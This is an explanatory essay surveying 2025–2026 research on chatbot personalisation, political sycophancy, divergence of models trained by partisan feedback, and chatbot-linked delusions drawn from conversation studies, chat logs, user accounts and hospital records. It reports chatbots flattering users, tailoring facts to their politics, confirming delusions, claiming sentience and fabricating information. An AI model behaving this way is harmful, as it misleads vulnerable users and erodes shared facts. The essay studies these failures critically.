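Banyas and colleagues therefore ran a control in which a single persona asked each model the same question about the health effects of genetically modified food 100 times. In 20 of the 25 models, responses to different personas were less similar than repeated responses to the same one. If personas made no difference and each model were equally likely to fall on either side, at least 20 models would show this pattern about once in 500 tries. Those odds are rough because models from the same company resemble one another.

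A measure based on names gave weaker results. The researchers extracted the organisations, places and people mentioned in each response, then divided the number of names two responses shared by the number of different names across both. If one response cites the Census Bureau, the Federal Reserve and Zillow, and another cites the Census Bureau, the Federal Reserve and Redfin, the overlap is two out of four, or 0.5. Only 14 of the 25 models varied more across personas than in the control, and chance would produce at least that many about a third of the time. Banyas and colleagues conclude that personas mainly change what a response emphasises, while the names in it stay much the same.

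The control used only one topic, genetically modified food, and one persona. That topic scored 0.8720 in the main experiment, above the average topic. If the control was compared with all 15 topics, part of the difference would come from the choice of topic. Repeating every question for several personas would settle this.

Some tailoring is also harmless or useful. When asked whether the US-Mexico border was secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler responses, which compared border documents to a library card. Qwen3-Max began some responses with border enforcement and others with the border's length. The personas who got the enforcement opening had an average age of 39 and were 51 per cent female, compared with 21 and 64 per cent for those who got the border's length. Banyas and colleagues infer that the model links age and sex with political views about the border. The model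 may instead have given younger people a more basic introduction.

The persona template in *ConsistencyAI* has no line for political views, the detail that seems to matter most. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a user's stated political preference accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in Claude Haiku 5.5's answers that other attributes left unexplained, and about 10 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. No other attribute reached 1 per cent. The *ConsistencyAI* scores may therefore understate the differences between users whose politics a chatbot knows.

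Chatbots may adapt to a user's politics without being told what they are. *AI Pandering* used language models to play users who held various political views but did not name their ideology. In conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, chatbots moved towards the user's initial view 60 to 90 per cent of the time. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. The differing news recommendations could do the most lasting damage to users' hold on shared facts, because people who trust different sources have no agreed way to settle a dispute.

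Leaving out the persona doesn't guarantee a neutral baseline. Standard questionnaires usually place leading models on the political left, but Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that these tests pick up sycophancy towards whoever the model infers is asking.

### Why similar answers can still disagree

A similarity of 0.8555 does not mean that two users received 86 per cent of the same facts. "Rents rose by 4 per cent last year" and "rents fell by 4 per cent last year" would probably have close embeddings because they share a subject and almost all their words, but they cannot both be true. The library card comparison, by contrast, lowers similarity even when the underlying facts are the same. Technical failures also lower it. Mistral Medium 3.1 had the lowest score for any model on any topic, 0.4880, on the Israeli-Palestinian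 conflict, where several of its responses were empty or invalid.

Responses can also differ without contradicting each other. One Qwen response on the origins of the same conflict stressed that Arab leaders had rejected the United Nations partition plan. Another stressed that Jewish and Arab nationalists both sought self-determination in the same territory. Both statements are accurate, but readers might blame different people for the conflict depending on which one they saw.

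To measure agreement directly, researchers would have to split each response into separate claims and judge whether each pair of claims matches, contradicts or simply covers different ground. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The two neighbours who saw different crime figures can resolve their disagreement by swapping figures, but two users who have heard contradictory claims need a way to find out which is false. Researchers could then estimate tailoring as

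difference between users − difference between repeated answers to the same user.

Researchers should also check whether the remaining differences follow a social division. If the differences are random, most groups of friends would still know most of the facts between them. But if supporters of one party regularly hear different facts from supporters of the other, they can't learn the missing facts from people in their own party.

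### When a user's history changes the answer

Personalisation can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, count an error as caused by personalisation if the model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. This excludes questions the model gets wrong even without the history.

The test set has 1,000 questions linked to the chat histories of 500 users. Half require the user's history to answer, and the other half are factual questions with the same correct answer for everyone. The researchers tested three openly available models with four common methods of personalisation. The personalised models answered between 8.8 and 40.4 per cent of the factual questions correctly. The researchers built the test to study this failure, so the figures do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

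Two further results suggest that the history caused the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers included more history. They then trained a small classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, when the history was interfering with a factual answer, and weakened or removed its influence in those cases. For the model with the lowest score, correct factual answers rose from 8.8 to 80.4 per cent, while accuracy on personal questions hardly changed, from 35.6 to 34.8 per cent. So personalisation does not have to reduce accuracy this much, although a company can use the method only on a model whose internals it can access.

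Sun and colleagues also tested whether the errors spread to learners, using small language models as pupils and larger ones as tutors. The pupils asked about 100 facts they had previously got wrong, and their accuracy afterwards was 10.5 per cent lower on average when the tutor was personalised. Unlike people, the pupils had no friends, newspapers or earlier suspicions to draw on, so the result is weak evidence of how many people would believe the errors. A five-day trial of personalisation, described later, involved people.

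If a chatbot's errors depend on each user's history, they will tend to differ from user to user. Suppose it gives each of two users the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the errors in their answers are unrelated. Both users will receive the right answer to about 81 per cent of questions, and they will rarely receive the same wrong one. A 10-point loss of accuracy would therefore reduce their agreement by nearly twice as much. Researchers could measure this effect by asking a model the same question with many different user histories.

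### When people with different politics choose different models

Besides the differences that arise within a single model, models could drift apart if each one learns from a different public. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, call this a "centrifugal alignment spiral". The spiral can occur only if people choose models partly by their politics, their feedback changes the models, and those changes influence which model people choose next.

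Some evidence suggests that people choose AI models along political lines. In a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. About 71 per cent of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred, possibly because they thought it was better. *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* also mentions research suggesting that users prefer personalised chatbots that share their politics, even though such chatbots leave them less informed.

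To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated preferences derived from American opinion surveys. Democrats supplied 90 per cent of the feedback for one copy, and Republicans 90 per cent for the other. They then gave both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. They repeated the whole procedure five times for each of three models.

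| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

Some of this divergence may be accidental. Two copies trained on identical feedback would also differ a little, and the researchers did not train such a pair for comparison. But in all five runs for each model, the copy trained mainly by Democrats gave answers that leaned more Democratic on average. If the direction were random, this would happen in all five runs of a given model once in 32 tries. The copies differed less with gentler training, on 3.1 per cent of questions for Qwen and 3.8 per cent for Mistral.

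The copies differed less when more of their feedback came from the whole population. In a smaller test, run once at each setting, they differed on 31.9 per cent of questions when each learned only from its own audience, 16.9 per cent when half the feedback came from the whole population, and 3.8 per cent when all of it did.

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users and four models, which they placed on a political scale from −1 to 1. After each round of choices, every model moves according to the rule

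new position = old position + η × (audience average − old position) − λ × old position.

Here η is how strongly the model responds to its audience, and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back to the centre. With a fixed audience, the model settles at η/(η + λ) times the audience's average position. At the main settings, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, it moves five-sixths of the way from the centre to that average. Raising λ to 0.05 reduces this to half. In the simulation, however, audiences change as models move. A model that drifts left attracts more users from the left, and their feedback moves it further left.

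The simulation does not show that this is happening. The human experiment's results are consistent with some settings at which the models drift apart and others at which they do not. The 90/10 audiences were a deliberate stress test, and nobody has checked whether users would notice the differences that such training creates. The survey questions measured opinions, so the results show how models might come to favour different policies but are not direct evidence that they would state different facts.

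A single company could avoid the split by training one model to answer Democrats and Republicans differently. In an exploratory test, Mistral-7B trained this way changed its answer on 19 to 24 per cent of questions depending on the user's stated party. Users would then get different answers from the same model, and outsiders would find the division harder to see. In an article from Stanford's business school, Andrew Hall sees some merit in openly offering models with different political views, since no company would then dictate values to everyone. He also worries that people would choose a model that tells them only what they already believe.

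### How conversations change the spread of opinion

Differences between answers matter most if they change what people think. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied this by comparing chatbot conversations with deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again.

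Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals included building new nuclear plants, giving every adult $1,000 a month and making chatbots inoffensive by default. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six leading models, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel.

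When deliberation had raised or lowered average support for a proposal, chatbot conversations about it tended to move support in the same direction. The travel conversations showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence was broadly desirable. They argue that people in a deliberative poll change their minds after hearing opposing reasons, so a similar pattern of change is a good sign. They accept that a chatbot may produce that pattern in a different way, and that briefing materials can never be wholly free of bias.

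To see whether people came closer together, which the averages do not show, the researchers measured the spread of the ratings (their standard deviation) and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican.

| Measure, in points on the 0 to 10 scale | Change after chatbot conversations | Change after deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion | +0.11 on US politics, +0.10 on chatbot policy | −0.13 |
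| Gap between party averages | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The gap between party averages and the spread of opinion across all users can change independently. Suppose three Democrats rate a proposal 5, 6 and 7, and three Republicans rate it 3, 4 and 5. After talking to chatbots, the Democrats rate it 4, 6 and 8, and the Republicans 2, 4 and 6. The party averages are still 6 and 4, so a study that compared only those would find no change. But people within each party have moved apart, which raises the standard deviation across all six from about 1.3 to 1.9.

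Spread rose by only 0.1, although individual ratings moved by about one point on average, because movements in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The rise from before to after was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07). If discussing the topic had no effect on spread, a difference at least that large would still appear about 7 times in 100. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the conversations pushed people apart. There is somewhat better evidence that they failed to bring the parties together, since the gap between the parties hardly moved, whereas deliberation had clearly narrowed it.

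Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason. A chatbot may go along with each user's starting view, while people in a deliberative poll have to listen to their opponents. Their experiment didn't test this, and people weren't randomly assigned to the chatbot or the polls. The polls were held in earlier years with different people, who also had briefing materials and experts. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought people closer together, but they used unfamiliar problems. Many Americans have held views on taxes and climate policy for years. To isolate the effect of sycophancy, researchers could assign people to more and less sycophantic versions of one chatbot and compare how far apart their views end up.

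The ratings in *DeliberationBench* measure attitudes to policy, so they provide no direct evidence about factual agreement. Two people can agree on every fact about the cost and safety of nuclear power and still disagree about building more plants, because one worries more about climate change and the other about public debt. Others might support the plants for reasons that contradict each other. A wider spread of attitudes may even be healthy if people have understood a proposal better and seen how it fits their own values.

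Research on political knowledge comes closer to answering this question. In British trials with 2,858 people, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that chatbots increased people's political knowledge as much as web searches did. That is encouraging for accuracy, but groups can all learn more and still end up with different facts. Researchers with such data could measure agreement by comparing participants' answers to each question, within and between parties.

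### When everyone makes the same mistake

The six models in *DeliberationBench* had very similar effects on opinion, which suggests that which popular chatbot people chose did not yet divide them much. But this similarity also suggests that a single slant or error could reach nearly everyone. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports that learning about a historical event from a popular chatbot can shift people's views of it, even when they ask a basic, neutral question. If millions of people ask that question, their views may all shift the same way.

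Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, have modelled this kind of convergence for writing style. In one version, each writer's style gradually settles at

(1 − λ) × the writer's preferred style + λ × the shared model's style,

where λ now stands for the pressure to conform. As λ approaches 1, the differences between writers disappear, whereas personalised models can preserve them. Thejaswi and colleagues measure diversity by the average difference between all pairs of writers. They point out that some convergence is useful, because shared conventions make writing clearer.

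It is good for people to converge on the right answer to a factual question, but errors that everyone shares are a problem. Suppose 101 people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote among them will almost always be right, because the errors cancel out. If they all adopt the answers of a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time, each person becomes better informed, but the majority is now wrong on one question in ten. Thejaswi and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing more generally that advice from a shared algorithm can benefit each person who follows it and still leave the group worse off.

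Measuring only accuracy or only agreement would not reveal the problem, so researchers have to separate agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones. Yes-or-no questions don't work for this because two people who are both wrong must give the same answer. The table shows how two people would answer 100 four-option questions on average if the wrong options were equally tempting.

| Situation | Accuracy of each person | Both right | Same wrong answer | Total agreement |
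|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly informed, unrelated errors | 60% | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| Well informed, unrelated errors | 90% | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| Both copy one chatbot | 80% | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Each copies a personalised chatbot, unrelated errors | 80% | 64 | 1 | 65 |

The two people who copy one chatbot agree more than the well-informed pair, although they know less. What gives them away is the 20 identical wrong answers. If the two people's accuracies are *a* and *b*, and each question has *k* options, then

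shared error beyond chance = share of identical wrong answers − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1).

For this pair the expected share is 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 1.3 per cent, so nearly all of their shared error needs an explanation. A chatbot is only one possible explanation, because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are popular misconceptions that people held long before chatbots existed.

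A randomised trial could tell these explanations apart. Researchers would assign people to one of two chatbots known to make different mistakes, then compare pairs who used the same chatbot with pairs who used different ones. Popular misconceptions would affect both kinds of pair equally. If pairs who used the same chatbot gave more identical wrong answers, the extra ones must have come from the chatbot. The trial would also show fragmentation if users of different chatbots agreed less than users of the same one.

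Testing for both problems matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Pooling feedback kept the two copies of a model from drifting apart, but it would also spread any error in that feedback to every model. Törnberg and colleagues add that someone has to decide whose preferences count towards the common target, and that minorities may need protection from it.

Researchers should also find out how easily people give up the errors they share. The visitors who all had the wrong time for the last bus corrected themselves as soon as they saw the timetable. If they had instead checked with one another or asked the same chatbot again, they would have heard the same wrong time.

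## What do real conversations and case reports show?

Some people, like Anna, talk to a chatbot about the same subject night after night. Researchers can study them through chat logs, medical records, and accounts from users and their families. These sources cover longer and more extreme conversations than an experiment could ethically produce. But they rarely show what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

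### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest study comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Language models read the conversations so that the researchers did not have to look at private messages.

One measure was reality distortion potential, a rating of the risk that a conversation leads the user to distorted beliefs. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were almost certainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale.

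| Level | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information, corrects misunderstandings and is suitably modest about what it knows |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief, leaves a misperception unchallenged or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms a delusional belief or gives fabricated information |

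Opus rated about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) severe. The researchers also analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe ratings, about 0.5 per cent of the sample.

The severe level combines two different problems. A chatbot that confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them gets the same rating as one that invents a reference for a school essay. Only the first concerns the user's reality testing. The invented reference is an ordinary hallucination, which the student may discover by looking for the book. Fabrication was rare across the moderate and severe conversations combined, but it could still be common among the severe ones, which are a much smaller group.

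The researchers compared Opus's ratings with human labels, and more than 95 per cent fell within one level of the human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening step also lost some relevant conversations, keeping almost 90 per cent of those with a moderate or severe problem of any kind the study measured.

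False alarms matter more when what is being counted is rare. A rate of 0.076 per cent amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to just one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as precise estimates. They calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones, but they expect rates to differ substantially between chatbots.

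A conversation can be risky without changing what the user believes, so Opus searched the conversations rated moderate or severe for signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. The researchers call this actualised distortion. Opus found such signs in 0.048 per cent of all conversations. Some of these were rated only moderate, so they fall outside the 0.076 per cent rated severe. Some users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and others ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

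Sharma and colleagues think 0.048 per cent is probably a lower bound, since many users never tell the chatbot what they did next. But a user may write "this makes so much sense" out of politeness. A model given only the transcript also often can't determine whether a belief is false. For example, a woman who thinks her colleagues are plotting against her may be right.

### Beliefs about other people

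Problems were much more common when people discussed their personal lives. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating, compared with about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and less than 1 per cent for software development. These percentages cannot be compared with the 0.076 per cent figure, because they include moderate ratings and two other problems, in which users hand moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot.

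Claude most often risked distorting a user's view of reality by validating what the user already believed. The second most common way was false precision, which means giving a specific answer about something nobody can know. Less often, Claude diagnosed people it had never met, made up information or interpreted tarot cards. The beliefs at risk were most often about what other people think and feel, like Anna's belief about her friend.

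In most of these conversations, the distortion grew over time. Users asked for confirmation of a belief, received it and built on it, but rarely tested it. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof that the user was under surveillance. The pattern resembles the spirals that Chandra and colleagues modelled, but a transcript can't show what the same user would have believed after talking to an impartial chatbot.

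In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. But approval was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often because they already regretted it. Users who still hold a false belief have no reason to complain, unlike those who regret sending a message that Claude wrote.

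These ratings do not prove that people prefer distortion. People rated whole conversations, and they may have liked the warmth or some useful advice. None of them saw an alternative reply that challenged the belief.

The problem became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued gradually over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Fewer people may also have sent feedback about simple mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

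### Twenty evenings, twenty transcripts

Because of privacy restrictions, the researchers saw each conversation on its own. Anna's three weeks of conversations would have been about twenty unconnected transcripts to them. They might have rated each one as mild, because the replies were sympathetic and contained no errors. They could not have seen that she grew more certain each week, or that she went from quoting her brother to dismissing him.

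The share of conversations that are severe also does not show how many people are affected. At a rate of 0.076 per cent, if every user has 200 conversations a year and severe ones occur at random, about 14 per cent of users will have at least one during the year. If severe conversations are concentrated among people who each have ten, only about 1.5 per cent of users will have any. The same rate could therefore mean brief exposure for many people or a sustained problem for a few.

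### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, instead follows a few people across many conversations. It uses the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose relatives did. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

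The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing isolation or a chatbot dismissing counter-evidence. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply the codes to every message. On a test set of 560 messages, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, slightly below the 0.61 among the human raters themselves. But agreement was only 0.08 on whether the chatbot had overstated its own abilities.

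Two of the researchers also read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts, so nearly four in ten of the violence flags were wrong. Sharma and colleagues also used a language model to assign their severe rating, which was rare. For privacy reasons, they could not read every flagged transcript to check the rating.

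More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. One user discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient in all but one of the logs.

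When a message from either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long, on average, as it was after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to write romantic messages and to continue.

We can't tell from these logs which chatbot behaviors are dangerous, because the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions and had none from users who came to no harm. If chatbots flatter unharmed users just as often, flattery alone does not explain what happened to these 19 people. Moore and colleagues therefore say that their codes describe delusional conversations but cannot be used to identify them, although researchers also use such logs to build tests for new models.

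### Why the same logs give 15 and 45 per cent

Estimates of the share of messages in these logs that are delusional range from about 15 per cent to more than 45 per cent, because researchers counted different things.

| Share | What counts as delusional | Messages included |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5% | User endorses a delusion | User messages |
| 15.3% | The same, in a slightly smaller set of messages | User messages |
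| 28.6% | Chatbot endorses a delusion | Chatbot messages |
| 22.4% | Either of them endorses a delusion | All messages in the smaller set |
| Over 45% | Any of eight codes related to delusions | All messages, averaged across users |

The first and last figures are from Moore and colleagues. The 15.3 and 28.6 per cent figures are from Mehta and colleagues, from the same research group, and combining their counts gives the 22.4 per cent.

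The broadest figure includes messages that merely touch on related themes. In some, a user treats the chatbot as a person with rights. In others, the chatbot talks about awakening or claims an ability it lacks. A lonely user could write such messages without having a clinical delusion.

The broadest figure also gives each user equal weight, however much they wrote. Suppose one user sends 50,000 messages, of which 10 per cent are delusional, and another sends 1,000, of which 80 per cent are. The average of the two users' rates is 45 per cent, but only about 11 per cent of all the messages are delusional. The best figure for how often users expressed a delusion of their own is about 15 per cent, though it describes only people whom the researchers selected because they had delusions.

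### Whether the chatbot influences the user

The chatbots in these logs endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as the users did. They may still have only echoed and elaborated what users already believed, in which case the users would have been just as deluded without them. People had delusions about radio and television too, and few would say those technologies caused the illness. But influence may run both ways, so that delusional messages from either the user or the chatbot make further delusional messages from the other more likely.

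Mehta and colleagues built a statistical model to compare these two accounts. For each message a user sends, the model estimates the odds that it endorses a delusion:

log-odds = user's baseline + influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages + influence of the user's own earlier delusional messages.

A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. Each delusional message adds to the influence, which then fades at a steady rate, so the effects of several in quick succession build up. Together, the equations describe four pathways of influence, each with a strength and a half-life. The half-life is the number of turns it takes the influence to halve, counting only turns by whoever is being influenced.

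| Pathway | Strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average influence across the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.09 |

The second row means that, in the model, one delusional message from the chatbot at full strength raises a typical user's chance of endorsing a delusion from about 5 per cent (with no earlier influence) to about 15 per cent. The user's effect on the chatbot is much stronger at first but fades faster.

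The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, because chatbots tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. A chatbot that would not endorse a new delusion might therefore keep elaborating one it has already endorsed. Mehta and colleagues suggest testing both whether chatbots avoid endorsing delusions and whether they can recover after endorsing one.

The researchers tested whether influence ran both ways by removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the model and fitting it again. The fit became much worse, far more than chance would explain. The chatbot's earlier messages therefore help to predict what the user will write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it does not prove that the chatbot's messages caused what the user wrote, just as a falling barometer helps to predict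 rain without causing it.

Something outside the logs could cause both the chatbot's stranger replies and the user's worsening delusions. For example, a user who has not slept for two nights might send stranger prompts, get stranger replies, and then become more delusional because of the lack of sleep.

Errors in the labels could also produce a better fit. Suppose a user who already believes she is receiving signals writes only "it happened again", and the language model that labels the messages marks this as harmless. The chatbot replies that the signal has returned, and the model marks both this reply and her next message as delusional. The chatbot's reply then predicts her next message, although her belief has not changed. Such errors are common, since human raters disagreed with the model's label on about a third of the user messages it had marked as delusional. The model also labeled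 each message with the three preceding ones as context, so a delusional reply could lead it to mark an ambiguous message after it as delusional. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats the labels as error-free.

The logs are evidence against the idea that the chatbots only repeated what users told them, though they cannot rule it out. An experiment that exposed people to delusions for weeks would provide better evidence, but it would be unethical.

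### Reports from users and families

People who report harm can describe events outside the conversation that chat logs don't record. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Pairs of clinicians coded the accounts, and a third clinician settled disagreements.

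Of the 185 accounts, 102 clearly described delusions. Among these, 58 included grandiose beliefs, 47 a belief that the AI was conscious and 35 persecutory beliefs. Across all 185 accounts, 57 per cent mentioned social isolation, 33 per cent the breakdown of a relationship and 17 per cent the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide.

In 50 of the 102 accounts with delusions, the chatbot reportedly validated the person's beliefs. It did not necessarily challenge them in the other 52, because the clinicians could count only what people chose to mention and had no transcripts to check.

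Accounts by other people were 54 percentage points more likely to mention isolation than users' own accounts, and 38 points more likely to mention a loss of insight. Users in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, so their own reports would miss it. But relatives may write only when the situation is alarming, and their form asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from others.

The form also affects how many accounts mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The share was 55 per cent among users' own accounts but only 9 per cent among accounts by other people, whose form had no question about earlier diagnoses. The overall figure of 32 per cent is therefore weak evidence that most of these people had been well. Only about 8 per cent of users mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder. The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 45 per cent of all accounts, but they often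 disagreed about which ones, with an agreement of only 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The accounts and the chat logs are not independent evidence, because the Human Line Project was a source for both and some people may appear in both. Morrin and colleagues present their results as an early warning and make no claim about how common such harm is or what causes it.

### Hospital records

Hospital records also cover patients who never contacted a support group. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, 7 October), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) reviewed records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. They looked for "AI psychosis", a label for psychosis that appears linked to chatbot use. It is not a formal diagnosis. An earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic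 medical setting*, describes searching the records for keywords such as "ChatGPT". According to Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, the researchers then read the notes of patients diagnosed with psychosis.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports 28 cases among 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, or 0.013 per cent. An earlier review of psychiatric case notes by Olsen and colleagues, which Moore and colleagues cite, found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

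Bergson and colleagues also had two comparison groups. One consisted of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Lee describes the other as everyday chatbot users.

| Patients | Number | In their first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, no evidence of use | 28 | 29% |
| Everyday chatbot use | 17 | 18% |

If the first two groups did not differ, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100. People in the early stages of psychosis may therefore be especially easy for a chatbot to affect. But clinicians probably ask more questions when someone first becomes ill, including about chatbots, and there are no earlier episodes to suggest another explanation. A patient who has been in care for ten years may use a chatbot just as intensively without anyone recording it.

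The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. It was the subject of the delusion in 6 cases and had set off new symptoms in only 3, by Lee's count. The researchers inferred these roles from clinical notes, using a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

### Cases out of how many?

In *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, Dolan (2026) reports that chatbots were linked to worsening symptoms in a small fraction of patients. The published rate, 0.013 per cent, is calculated over all 215,712 patients, including people who never used a chatbot, and the records do not show how many did. If half of them did, the rate among users would be 0.026 per cent. If clinicians had also recorded only one case in ten, it would be 0.26 per cent, twenty times the published figure. Lee points out that a case goes unrecorded if nobody asks about chatbots.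 The records also exclude people who never sought treatment.

The 61 per cent is the share of cases who were in their first episode. To find the risk that a first-episode patient becomes a case, we again need a denominator, the number of first-episode patients the centre treated. The table assumes, for illustration, that the centre treated 10,000 patients with psychosis, and shows how the same 28 cases would look with two different mixtures of first-episode and other patients.

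| Patients treated (invented) | Cases in first episode | Cases in later episodes | Risk in first episode | Risk in later episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 first-episode, 8,000 later | 17 | 11 | 0.85% | 0.14% |
| 6,000 first-episode, 4,000 later | 17 | 11 | 0.28% | 0.28% |

First-episode patients are about six times as likely to be affected in the first mixture, but the risks are the same in the second. The comparison groups suggest that first-episode patients are over-represented among the cases, but these groups are too small and too selected for estimating a risk.

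Even a detailed case report can't show whether a chatbot caused a user's delusions. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. Her case shows that delusions in chatbot users are not always a relapse of a known illness. But psychosis often begins in a person's twenties, and most people of that age now have access to a chatbot, so some would develop delusions while using one even if chatbots had no effect.

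Coincidence alone would produce many such cases. Morrin and colleagues say 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. At an illustrative rate of 20 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, there would be 180,000 new cases a year among them even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised the rate by a tenth, it would cause another 18,000 cases a year, and no collection of case reports could distinguish those from the rest.

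### If the illness came first

Becoming ill may lead people to use chatbots more, rather than the other way around, a problem called reverse causation. People who are becoming ill often sleep badly and withdraw from friends, and a chatbot is available at three in the morning. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

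If people with early signs of psychosis use chatbots more than others do, chatbot use can be strongly associated with psychosis even when it does no harm. Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 have early signs of psychosis, and 80% of them talk to a chatbot every night, compared with 10% of everyone else. Thirty per cent of those with early signs develop psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot, and nobody else does.

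| Group | People | Develop psychosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nightly users | 1,070 | 24 | 2.2% |
| All other people | 8,930 | 6 | 0.07% |
| Nightly users with early signs | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Other people with early signs | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Nightly chatbot users seem to be 33 times as likely to develop psychosis, but the difference disappears among people who already had early signs. To make that comparison, researchers need to know who had early signs before they began using the chatbot heavily, and none of the studies of logs, accounts or records measured this.

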